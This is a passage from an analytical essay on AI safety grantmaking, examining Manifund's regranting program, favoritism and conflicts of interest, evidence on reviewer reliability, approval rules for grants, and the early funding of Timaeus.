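Some of the 2025 grants did reach further. Besides the Lyptus grants, regrantors made grants of $5,000 or less for travel to a safety conference in New Zealand, a group in Germany and a trip from China to a conference on controlling AI systems. The 2026 regrantors also include Schneider, whose contacts in China policy overlap little with those of most safety researchers. Regrantors like him would do more to widen the program's reach than another researcher from a leading AI company, even one with better technical judgement.

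Open applications can bring in people whom no regrantor knows. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inside of AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund's website. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* cites it as an example of the program bringing regrantors projects they might not otherwise have seen. In such cases, regrantors find the project through the website and then decide whether it is good. The Long-Term Future Fund also took applications from anyone.

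An open call does not reliably reach outsiders either. The Future Fund's call drew more than 1,700 applications, but few came from the startup founders in neighboring fields whom Beckstead and colleagues had hoped to attract. Manifund now plans to look for people more actively, through paid or informal scouts. It may also build a database of everyone in AI safety and use language models to search it for people who should apply. The database would work only as far as the useful facts about people can be written down, and a central funder could use it just as well.

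### What neighbors know about each other

Nobody has run an experiment on whether local knowledge helps funders find people in AI safety. The best evidence from elsewhere is *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, a 2022 paper in the *American Economic Review* by Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth. They studied 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in western India. Small groups of neighbors ranked one another on several questions, including who would earn the most from extra capital. The researchers then gave $100 grants to about a third of the owners, chosen at random, and followed everyone's profits.

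Because recipients were chosen at random, the researchers could compare owners of the same rank with and without grants, and so tell whether neighbors were predicting who would benefit from a grant or merely naming people who were already doing well. The average owner earned a return of 9.4% a month on the grant, while those whom their neighbors ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24% to 30%. Following the rankings would therefore have produced roughly three times the return of giving at random.

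The researchers also told some groups that their rankings would affect who received a grant. These groups gave less accurate answers, because people ranked their relatives and close friends too high. Small payments for truthful answers reduced the problem.

The experiment strongly supports the idea that people know useful things about those around them. It offers less support for giving those people a budget, because the neighbors only gave advice while the researchers running the experiment controlled the money. A simple ranking was enough to pass the neighbors' knowledge to outsiders, at least when nothing was at stake. A central funder could likewise ask researchers in many places to rank people they know, without making any of them a regrantor.

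Several differences limit how far the result transfers to AI safety. The owners' profits showed within months whether their neighbors had been right, but a safety researcher's colleagues may disagree for years about whether the work was good. Everyone in the experiment was already on the researchers' list, so the experiment tested whether neighbors could judge people, not whether they could discover them. The neighbors' rankings also had to beat only chance and basic data about each business, and a fund manager who reads a researcher's papers and calls two references would be much harder to beat.

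The finding that neighbors were less honest when their reports could influence who got $100 probably transfers better to regrantors. A regrantor decides alone, usually has at least $50,000 to give, and often chooses among friends and colleagues.

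## Favoritism and conflicts of interest

The neighbors in Amravati who ranked their relatives too high were showing favoritism. In grantmaking, favoritism means funding someone because of a personal, financial or professional tie, apart from what the funder learned through that tie about the quality of their work. A regrantor who funds a former colleague because she always finishes what she starts is using local knowledge. But the regrantor is showing favoritism if they would have rejected an equally good project from a stranger they knew to be just as reliable.

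Suppose a regrantor funds strangers only when the expected benefit is at least $10 per dollar granted. A friend applies with a project that looks on paper as if it would return $8 per dollar. If the regrantor knows from working with the friend that the project will return $12, the grant is a good one. If the regrantor expects only $8 and funds it anyway, they have applied a lower standard to a friend. In both cases, a donor sees a friend with an unimpressive application get the money. Asking the regrantor may not help, because an honest one may be unable to prove what they know, and a biased one may sincerely believe that the friend is exceptional.

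The results of the grants also don't show whether a regrantor favors friends. If the friends are unusually talented, most grants to them will succeed even if the regrantor holds them to a lower standard, as in the police search example. A donor would have to compare the weakest grants to friends with the weakest grants to strangers, and few regrantors make enough grants for that comparison.

### Expertise and bias in medical research

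In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) measured reviewers' information and bias separately at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for research money. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the method and the size of the effects.

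The draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get more citations, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members had similar scientific records to temporary ones but more influence, partly because they wrote first assessments of eight to ten applications each, while temporary members wrote one or two.

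Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants, which average $1.7 million, have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. She therefore counted citations to articles that applicants published on their proposed topics so soon after the decision that the grant could not have funded them.

This measure let her tell bias from expertise. Bias raises the chances of every applicant in a reviewer's area, good or bad, while expertise raises the chances of good applicants and lowers those of bad ones.

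Li found both patterns. One more permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, from the average of 21.4% to about 22.1%. A moderately better application would have raised it by the same amount. But the link between an application's quality and its funding was also over 50% stronger when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. Treating these applicants like any others would have removed both the bias and the expertise, and made the funded research 2% to 3% worse, as measured by later citations and publications.

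In the published version, Li concludes slightly more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%. So the two effects nearly canceled out, and in a setting with a little more bias, the harm could have outweighed the benefits.

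Regranting may well be such a setting. NIH kept an applicant's coauthors, advisers, advisees and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote, so Li measured the effect of intellectual closeness, not of friendship. Ethan Perez's $100,000 grant to Forethought from his Manifund budget involved the kind of intellectual tie Li studied, since he wrote that its work was among the biggest influences on his own research. Joel Becker lived in a shared house with Robert Long for months, and Li's results provide little evidence about ties like that.

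Regrantors also lack a committee to correct them. In the model behind Li's study, a reviewer recommends a project in their own area if

expected quality > U − B

where U is the value of what the committee would get by turning the project down, and B is the reviewer's bias, the extra benefit they personally get if the project wins funding. The committee knows about the bias. If B is small, it still follows the advice, because a project the reviewer recommends is probably good enough. If B is too large, a recommendation tells the committee too little, and it refuses all such projects. A regrantor's choice goes ahead however large B is, unless the host or the donor steps in.

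Bias can also do harm that the 3% figure leaves out. Li's data cover only people who applied, and she told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution may never enter a field that looks clubby. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she said that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications.

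### Should regrantors be allowed to fund people they know?

A rule against funding acquaintances would prevent favors, but it would also stop regrantors from using what they know about those people. Suppose a regrantor's grants to strangers do $10 of good per dollar, while grants to acquaintances do $14 when based on that knowledge and $6 when made as favors. The rule would raise the average good done per dollar only if more than half of the grants to acquaintances were favors.

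Nobody knows the real share. Li's results suggest that a ban on funding anyone whose work the regrantor knows well would do more harm than good. They are weaker evidence about a narrower ban like NIH's, because that rule had already removed coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the decisions she studied. The favoritism in Amravati is better evidence about close personal ties.

Even the narrower ban, an NIH-style rule against funding advisees, would have stopped Evan Hubinger's grant to his former trainee Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus, a grant Richardson considers the "sweet spot" for regranting. A mentor has watched the trainee work for months and usually gains little personally from the grant, whereas a spouse or business partner may know the recipient just as well but shares in the money. It therefore makes sense to forbid grants to people whose income the regrantor shares, and to ask for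 disclosure and a second opinion when the regrantor has been the recipient's mentor, colleague or friend.

A regrantor who funds their own organization is a harder case because they know more about it than any outsider does but also have the most reason to overrate it.

### Two grants by Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his Manifund budget to AI Frontiers, the center's platform for articles about AI. He was advising the project and became its editor-in-chief. Manifund's regrantors had budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each, so this grant was larger than some regrantors' entire budgets.

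Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought the money was reasonably spent and the first articles were good, but he did not think the grant made good use of the regranting program. Donors who admire Hendrycks's own projects can give to the center directly, so those who give him a regranting budget are presumably paying for his ability to find and judge other people's work, which this grant did not use. Richardson did not want to ban such grants, but he thought they deserved extra skepticism.

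Hendrycks objected to using AI Frontiers as the example because it had been online for only a couple of weeks. He thought a fairer test would be his earlier grant to WMDP, a benchmark that measures whether AI models have knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He said that grant had similar characteristics but more time to show results.

He was right that two weeks was too short to judge AI Frontiers by its results, but Richardson's criticism did not depend on them. If WMDP has been very useful, that is stronger evidence that Hendrycks backs good projects of his own than that he would recognize a better project run by someone else. Donors could already judge his own projects from the center's public record.

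Still, if his own project was the best one he knew of, a rule against self-funding would have pushed the money into something worse. But he could have avoided the conflict of interest by asking a regrantor with no ties to the center to consider the project. If it was as good as he believed, someone else should have been willing to pay for at least part of it.

### How well the safeguards work

Manifund relies mainly on openness. It makes every grant public and suggests that anyone whose grant shouldn't be public go to another funder. Outsiders could therefore learn about the AI Frontiers grant and argue about it, but only after Hendrycks had made it.

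Publication also helps less when the explanation lacks detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another regrantor, gave $200,000 to the research organization Epoch AI for a new benchmark. The proposal contained very little information, for confidentiality reasons. Richardson understood why but disliked the result, because other funders could not learn from the grant and he could not tell whether the benchmark might speed up dangerous AI progress. The lack of detail would also have made it hard for outsiders to check for favoritism.

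A reader may also fail to notice a tie unless the regrantor points it out. Thomas Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his grant to Lightcone. Lauren Mangla, who also gave to Lightcone, disclosed that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Donors can use these notes to decide which grants to examine more closely, but they can't learn from them whether Larsen and Mangla would have given as much to a similar organization they had never worked with.

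Such notes also don't cover ties among the regrantors as a group. In May 2025, three regrantors each gave about $5,000 to the team behind the *AI 2027* forecast, which included Larsen, a fellow regrantor. Richardson mentions that Manifund had asked one of Epoch AI's leaders to become a regrantor for 2025, after Aschenbrenner's grant to Epoch. The three grants were small, and there is no sign that anyone traded favors. But people who expect to apply to each other for funding later have a reason to be generous and to withhold criticism.

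The host's review is the only one of these checks that can stop a payment. Manifund lets regrantors fund their own projects and promises to examine those grants more closely, but it also says it will "strongly defer" to regrantors. Under this closer examination, Manifund approved the large AI Frontiers grant, which its own reviewer later called a poor fit for the program.

The FTX Future Fund usually completed its check for conflicts and other risks within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had seen few grants that looked harmful or otherwise inappropriate. A quick check can catch a tie that the regrantor declares or that staff know about, but it is much less likely to reveal how far the tie influenced the decision. Staff would have found favors hardest to spot among the fifth of regrants, about $6 million of the $31 million, that they might not have made on their own judgement.

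A grant should be less likely to be a pure favor when several regrantors support it, because each commits part of a limited budget. Hubinger was the main funder of Timaeus's early research, but three others joined him, and together they gave $143,200. Richardson would have preferred the Epoch grant to have several backers too. Austin Chen of Manifund listed having a single regrantor as a common feature of grants that fit the program badly.

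The backers are not always independent, though. Ryan Kidd was one of the other three who funded Timaeus, and Hubinger had mentored Hoogland through Kidd's program, MATS. Of the $135,000 that regrantors gave Lightcone, $60,000 came from Larsen and Mangla, the two who had disclosed possible conflicts. Regrantors can also see who has already given. Hoogland told Richardson that public grants had helped his team build "momentum and credibility" with other funders, some of whom may have relied on Hubinger's opinion instead of forming their own.

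Manifund could require a second regrantor for every grant, but then regrantors would lose the freedom to back a project that nobody else understands. A less restrictive rule would require a second regrantor, with no tie to the recipient, only when the first has declared a conflict.

### Should regrantors' names be public?

The Future Fund published many of its regrants but kept the regrantors' names private, which led to a dispute in the comments on its June 2022 update. One reader asked for a list of regrantors by subject so that applicants could email the right person. Jeff Kaufman replied that regrantors would be overwhelmed with requests, and that the program was meant to let them use what they already knew. Ryan Carey warned that applicants could game a public list and that publishing one would make harmful grants more likely. Someone with a dangerous project could, for instance, try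 one regrantor after another until one agreed to fund it.

A commenter called Gavin accepted that keeping regrantors' identities secret risked nepotism and weak accountability, but he thought flattery of public regrantors was a greater danger. A public regrantor would have to wonder whether every new acquaintance wanted money, and Gavin knew a grantmaker who had quit partly for this reason. An applicant could also read everything a regrantor had written and design a project to please them.

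He also noted that the open call had balanced the secrecy by giving outsiders another way to apply. The fund had just announced that it had no plans to repeat the call in the next few months. Linch Zhang, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested that promising newcomers apply there instead. He doubted that flattering regrantors was clearly worse than what people in the community already did to get jobs, advice or introductions.

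Keeping regrantors' identities secret reduces flattery and gaming by outsiders, since a researcher in another country won't know whom to ask. It does little about favoritism, because people who work or live with a regrantor may well learn about the budget anyway, and it makes favoritism harder to expose. Manifund names its regrantors and lets anyone post a proposal, so outsiders have a chance to reach them and donors can check for conflicts of interest.

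A program could also keep regrantors' names private while they are choosing grants, then publish the names with the grants. Regrantors would be accountable for their past choices without getting a large number of requests at the start. But those who kept their budgets for another year would no longer be anonymous, and outsiders would still need another way to apply in the first round. Gavin proposed that regrantors anonymously describe what they are looking for and attach an application form.

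### Conflicts at central funders

Central funders draw their staff and evaluators from the same small field as regrantors, so they have many of the same ties. But if one person has a conflict, a colleague can take over the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a formal procedure for handling conflicts. In 2021, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start of a round and voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could not direct money to the applicant, and could join the discussion only to answer questions about the applicant.

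Oliver Habryka was an evaluator in a 2021 round that funded Lightcone, which he leads. Under the fund's rule, the money must have come through other evaluators. That rule offered real protection, which Hendrycks's grant to AI Frontiers lacked. But the evaluators spent hours in meetings together, and some may have found it awkward to turn down a colleague's organization. Only three evaluators in that round made their names public, so outsiders could not check the others for ties.

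The Long-Term Future Fund preferred managers who worked in the field, which made conflicts of interest more likely, but a manager with a close tie to an applicant could leave the decision to the others. Coefficient Giving also has colleagues who can step in. However, if a grant's investigator and its one approver have the same friends, the approver may not be much of a check on favoritism.

Coefficient Giving's best-known conflict of interest dates from 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy and recommended $30 million for OpenAI. It disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. These ties were closer than most that Manifund's regrantors have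 disclosed, and the grant was nearly six times as large as all the regrantors' grants since 2023 combined. The disclosure was frank, but as with Larsen's note on Lightcone, readers could not tell what Open Philanthropy would have done without the ties.

The Future Fund's staff gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was co-founded by William MacAskill, who also co-wrote the June update. That was almost half the total of the fund's regrants up to then. Beckstead and colleagues describe a conflict check for regrants but not for staff grants. The fund may have had one, and the charity may have deserved the money. Still, a donor who worries about regrantors funding their friends should have the same concern about the people who supervise them.

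Even a funder with no conflicts of interest can give mostly to insiders. More than half of the $9.6 million from the 2021 round in which Habryka took part went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long supported AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no formal connection to the movement, but many of its evaluators thought in similar terms. They may have favored groups they felt comfortable with, or they may have known which groups were good. Donors have the same difficulty telling favoritism from good judgment when a single regrantor funds a friend.

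The Future Fund's open call had a similar result, although anyone could apply. Beckstead and colleagues reported that most applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. One commenter objected that the call had been open for only three weeks, which gave outsiders with full-time jobs little time to develop an idea. Another had not heard of the fund until mid-April, several weeks after the deadline, despite having connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency. A longer and better advertised call might have reached more outsiders, but the fund shut down before it could try one.

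## Vetting: one person's judgement against a committee's

Even regrantors with no ties to the people they fund can make mistakes, and they usually decide alone. Manifund asks them to spend at least five hours a month on the work. A regrantor who spends the minimum and gives away $100,000 a year in grants of average size has about eight hours per grant, including finding the project and writing up the decision. Manifund's staff then check mainly for harm, illegality and conflicts of interest, so nobody is likely to stop a payment if the regrantor has overrated the project. At a central funder, at least one colleague could catch the mistake.

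### How closely each side looks

Grantmakers at central funders are often short of time too, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers openly said in their public notes what they had not checked. In Bergal and colleagues, Linch Zhang admitted he felt "shaky" about a $200,000 grant to build a prediction-market website, which was his first substantive investigation. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan, found it hard to judge the Japanese researchers on the invitation list and trusted the organizer to run the event well. Oliver Habryka had strong doubts about the direction of alignment researcher Alexander Turner's work, but supported a $220,000 grant to him because his earlier work had produced more insight than Habryka expected.

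Some regrantors' notes are similar. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI and used to be a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave Timaeus $50,000 from his Manifund budget. He was impressed by how quickly the group had built a team and produced work, but wrote that he had not had time to evaluate its research in depth. He also gave $10,530 for an introduction to singular learning theory, the mathematics Timaeus builds on. He compared the requested salary with PhD stipends, pay at safety nonprofits and Australian tech wages, but he would have needed to understand the theory much better to judge its promise.

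In these cases, both regrantors and central funders examined the people and costs more closely than the research. The main difference was that at the Long-Term Future Fund, other managers also scored each application.

### What a second opinion changes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how organizations combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any evaluator approves it, while in a hierarchy it needs everyone's approval. Regranting resembles a polyarchy, because an applicant can try a second regrantor after the first says no. Coefficient Giving's usual process, with an investigator and one approver, is closer to a hierarchy.

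A polyarchy, in which any one evaluator can fund a project, rejects fewer good projects (false negatives) but funds more bad ones (false positives).

Suppose two evaluators each approve a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2, independently of each other. Both reject a good project with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so at least one approves 91% of good projects. Both approve 49% of good projects (0.7 × 0.7). By the same arithmetic, at least one approves 36% of bad projects, and both approve 4%.

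| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 7.0 | 18.0 | 28% |
| Either of two | 9.1 | 32.4 | 22% |
| Both of two | 4.9 | 3.6 | 58% |
| At least two of three | 7.8 | 9.4 | 46% |

A funder that accepts either evaluator's approval, instead of requiring both, makes 4.2 more good grants and 28.8 more bad ones. This is worthwhile if

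4.2 × G > 28.8 × L, which means G > 6.9 × L

where G is the net gain from a good grant and L is the net loss from a bad one. If a bad grant achieves nothing and only wastes its cost, a good one has to do about eight times as much good as the same money would do elsewhere. Funders who practice hits-based giving hope for much more than that from their best grants. But they also expect such projects to be rarer. If only one proposal in 100 is good, the gain from a good grant has to be about 75 times the loss from a bad one.

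The strict rule does better when money is scarce. Suppose a funder can afford only eight grants and picks at random from the projects that pass. It will fund four or five good projects if both evaluators must approve, but fewer than two if one approval is enough.

By this reasoning, Manifund needs a second approval more than Coefficient Giving does. Manifund's regrantors share about $2 million a year, while Coefficient Giving says it is short of grantmakers rather than money. But a regrantor with a small budget can fund only the projects they feel surest about, which makes them stricter than the example assumes.

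Requiring a second approval also takes less time than the loose rule, because the second evaluator reads only the 25 projects that the first one approved instead of the other 75.

If two regrantors instead each read a different 100 proposals and decide alone, together they fund 14 good projects and 36 bad ones. If both read the same 100, no rule for combining their views could produce more than 10 good grants. So deciding alone makes most sense when good projects are going unread, as in the argument from local knowledge, and less sense for a well-known organization that several funders have already considered.

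A committee can reduce both kinds of error at once. When at least two of three evaluators must approve, they fund slightly more good projects than one evaluator would and about half as many bad ones. But this takes two to three times as many evaluations. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be, and how many of its members should have to agree, given what each evaluation costs.

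All these figures are based on the assumption that evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of the time, the second evaluator copies the first. When both must approve, they fund 6.0 good projects and 10.8 bad ones, and the share of grants that are good falls from 58% to 36%. If the second evaluator always copies the first, the share is 28%, the same as for one person.

Committee members who score an application from one investigator's notes can easily repeat the investigator's mistakes. If the investigator never asked whether the applicant had finished earlier projects, colleagues reading the notes won't know either. Regrantors influence each other too. Gleave was skeptical of the research two researchers planned to do in Montreal, but he gave $10,000 toward their move there, partly because enough other people were excited about the research.

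### Two regrants that Manifund's reviewer doubted

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI. The brief public proposal on Manifund, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, describes a pilot for a new benchmark and states that the money will pay for computing, data labeling, a software engineer and part of some researchers' salaries. Aschenbrenner wrote that he had found his discussions with the team very promising and reviewed a confidential budget. He thought a credible benchmark would help policymakers see how close AI was to important abilities, such as automating AI research.

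Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund. He would have preferred a fuller write-up but accepted that Epoch AI didn't want anyone to copy its idea before the release. He also thought highly of Epoch's earlier work and noted that Manifund gives its AI safety regrantors "considerable deference."

Richardson had other doubts besides the secrecy. Companies increasingly train their models by rewarding correct answers, so a benchmark with reliable answers could help them improve a model as well as measure it. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to everything except a set of problems that Epoch AI held back. Richardson did not know who would own the new benchmark. He also noted that Epoch AI already had substantial funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Aschenbrenner had already said that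 none of Epoch AI's other money was for this project, which made Richardson wonder whether Epoch AI's leaders and earlier funders valued the project less than the rest of its work.

Other donations to Epoch AI strengthen this last doubt. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah in January 2025, the same month as the regrant. Both gifts were for general support, so Epoch AI was free to spend some of that money on the pilot. It may have needed all of it for salaries and existing projects. But in that case the regrant may in effect have paid for whatever Epoch AI would have cut to make room for the pilot, which would make Aschenbrenner's case for the benchmark partly irrelevant.

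A second evaluator could have asked about ownership and general funds before Manifund paid. Aschenbrenner may have asked himself, since he had seen details that Richardson had not, but he doesn't mention either question in his published reasons.

Gleave's $100,000 regrant to SaferAI, a French organization that works on AI risk management, raised different problems. SaferAI expected to use its next $300,000 to hire researchers and research assistants, make more use of its part-time senior staff, and start paying its executive director, Siméon Campos. According to the proposal on Manifund, Campos had been supporting himself from other grants, and the leadership thought SaferAI could use more than €2 million in total.

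Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders lacked the experience to manage such rapid growth. If so, more money would achieve little until they learned to run a larger organization. He preferred paying Campos to hiring junior staff. SaferAI also had several other funders.

Gleave still supported the grant and favored giving SaferAI more. He argued that very few policy organizations in the EU had made any progress on AI safety, and he couldn't think of another in France, a country he considered crucial. SaferAI also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, which greatly limited its choice of funders.

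Gleave's defense is persuasive on counterfactual value, because an organization that can't take the largest funder's money needs regrantors more than Epoch AI did. His defense doesn't answer the worry about management, but he had raised that problem in his own comments, as had SaferAI in its proposal. Richardson didn't know the team and learned of the problem from these documents. So his review was a second opinion based on the same information, and he and Gleave disagreed mainly about how much the weakness mattered. A committee working from the same notes might have been just as divided.

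Chen saw a pattern in these two grants and the grant to AI Frontiers, the third that Richardson considered a poor fit for the program. All three were large ($100,000 or more) and went to established organizations that already had a lot of money. Each came from a single regrantor who was extremely busy.

Chen didn't think the grants were necessarily bad, and he didn't claim that the pattern always holds. He pointed out that most regrants have only one backer, although all three that Richardson cited as successes had at least two. Busy people are often busy because they are good at their jobs, and an organization with a strong record may use an extra dollar better than a new one would. Three grants are also a small sample, and one of the recipients, SaferAI, had an unpaid director and not much money.

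Grant size is the most useful part of the pattern, because a second opinion takes about as long on a large grant as on a small one but can protect more money. In the earlier example, a second evaluator who reads the 25 approved projects prevents 14.4 bad grants but also blocks 2.1 good ones. That keeps $72,000 away from bad projects if each grant is $5,000, and almost $2.9 million if each is $200,000. Manifund could ask for a second, independent opinion whenever a regrantor wants to give one recipient more than $100,000, and not require one for travel grants.

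### Do committees judge well?

A second opinion is useful only if it contains information about the project. Most of the evidence on this comes from scientific funders, which have several reviewers score the same application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's peer review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the quality of the applications, either in their scores or written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

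However, all 25 applications were fairly strong. NIH had funded some of them immediately and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Ranking good applications is harder than separating good ones from hopeless ones, so the reviewers might have agreed more about a typical mix of applications.

A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of applications of all kinds from four Norwegian funders. Its measure of reliability runs from 0, where differences in scores depend entirely on the reviewers and chance, to 1, where they depend entirely on the applications. A single review had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging all of an application's reviews, usually three to five, gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65.

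The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

R = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of independent reviewers. At the largest of the four funders, r was 0.23. Three reviewers would raise the reliability to 0.47, and five to 0.60. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hardly any funder could afford that.

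These figures also show how far to trust one person's enthusiasm. The largest funder's average score was about 5 out of 7. If a single reviewer gives an application 7, the best guess at a large group's average score for it is 5 + 0.23 × 2, or about 5.5. If three reviewers all give it 7, the best guess is about 5.9. A regrantor's high opinion of a project may need a similar reduction, and a small committee's would need a smaller one.

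Reliability only measures agreement, though, and a reviewer can disagree with the others because they know more. Someone who has worked with an applicant may give a score far from everyone else's and be right. The study would count that as unreliability, even though it is what supporters of regranting hope for. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialist reviewers to disagree less than others, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. They suggest that specialists notice more questions on which informed people differ, though specialists may also have received the most difficult applications. Reviewers who had to examine applications in depth disagreed about 6% less, so extra time seems to help a little.

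Reviewers can also be wrong when they agree. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that committees' scores only weakly predicted how much funded researchers went on to produce. If so, a committee may gain little from carefully ranking strong proposals.

Committees seem better at spotting weak applications than at picking the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers, using a hypothetical cutoff for funding. The pairs agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Some of this gap may arise because most scores fall below the cutoff, which makes it easy for two reviewers to agree on a refusal. Still, a rule requiring unanimous approval would have blocked many of the top applications.

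Averaging scores can have a similar effect. When the Long-Term Future Fund required an average score of 2.5, an application with scores of 3, 3 and 2 would have passed, while one with 5, 1 and 0 would have failed, even if the manager who gave it 5 was the only one who knew the applicant. Manifund makes regrantors individually responsible for their grants partly to avoid this. But some of these lone high scores will be mistakes, and the Norwegian figures suggest that this happens often.

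Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. According to Biocompare, Pier's group found in earlier research that discussion among reviewers made different panels disagree more with each other. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members' views may converge because they defer to a senior colleague or to whoever spoke first. A funder would learn more by collecting each person's score before anyone sees the others'.

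*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found less disagreement in a European research program where three experts usually assessed each proposal. Their individual scores were close to each other and to the score they agreed on after discussion. But the proposals were generally strong, so the experts may have given most of them similar scores. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because its applications scored so similarly that even small gaps could change their order.

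AI safety grantmakers may agree more or less than these reviewers. The applications they read are often shorter, and the field has fewer settled standards for good work. The Long-Term Future Fund could have used its managers' individual scores to measure how much they agreed, but it doesn't appear to have published such an analysis.

### Harmful projects and the host's veto

Loose approval rules are most dangerous when a project could do serious harm. If many people can each fund it alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it gets funded. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten regrantors consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one will fund it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty regrantors, it is about 64%.

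A host's veto can lower this risk. A single enthusiast can still fund an unusual project without persuading a committee, as long as the host considers it safe enough. Manifund, for example, can veto a grant for any reason. If a host independently catches half of all harmful projects, the 40% risk falls to 20%. Other funders might still pay for a project the host vetoes, just as they might for one a committee rejects.

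This works only if the host makes its own judgement. If it defers to the regrantor about harm, it repeats the regrantor's mistakes, like the second evaluator who always copies the first. Manifund deferred considerably to the regrantor when it approved the Epoch AI grant. Richardson later wrote that he feared the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities, which he said would make a global catastrophe more likely. Aschenbrenner expected the same benchmark to help governments prepare. Manifund could not settle that disagreement from the few sentences it published, but the proposal offered Manifund's staff more information on request.

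## How Manifund's regrants turned out

Manifund's oldest regrants are now more than three years old, so the projects they funded have had time to succeed or fail. Manifund publishes a record of all its regrants: 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects. Most of the 146 grants from the 2025 cycle are too recent to judge, so the evidence on results comes mainly from the 185 earlier ones, worth about $3.1 million.

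### Who has reviewed the grants

No outsider appears to have reviewed all of Manifund's regrants. At the end of 2023, Manifund rated its own program, giving 7 out of 10 to the part with five large regrantors (budgets of up to about $400,000) and 8 out of 10 to the part with eleven small ones (about $50,000 each). The closest thing to an outside review came that September, when the anonymous donor who funded the large budgets judged the regrants somewhat better than expected, but this donor had also chosen the large regrantors.

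Manifund also acknowledged that most of the large regrantors were too busy to look for projects, and that much of their money was still unspent a few weeks before the end of the year. Evan Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the exception. Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave then recommended so many grants at once that Manifund had to turn down two it would normally have approved. Manifund conceded that the best opportunities were unlikely to have appeared just before the budgets expired.

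Richardson's 2025 review covered three grants he admired and three he thought fitted the program badly. Manifund listed six successes for its 2026 fundraising appeal: Timaeus, Robert Long's research, Neuronpedia together with the researcher Joseph Bloom, the WMDP benchmark, ChinaTalk and Apollo Research. Austin Chen had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the best regrants in retrospect, and these six were Claude's top five choices and its eighth. The ranking is a weak independent check because most public information about small grants comes from the recipients and Manifund.

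The six successes received about $741,000. With the other grants Richardson discussed, the total is $1.3 million, about a quarter of all the money. No comparable review covers the rest.

### Timaeus, from $143,200 to $160 million

Timaeus is the most important case in Manifund's argument. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and their colleagues hoped to use singular learning theory to detect "phase transitions," the abrupt changes in which new structures form inside a neural network as it trains. Eventually, they hoped to catch dangerous abilities or goals as they formed. They asked for money to spend six months finding out whether this would work.

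Hubinger gave $100,000 in August 2023. Grants from Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch brought the regrantors' total to $143,200. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, it listed these grants as its funding and Hubinger as one of its two advisers.

Timaeus received a much larger grant within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recorded $426,000 for Timaeus through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Jaan Tallinn also largely funded.

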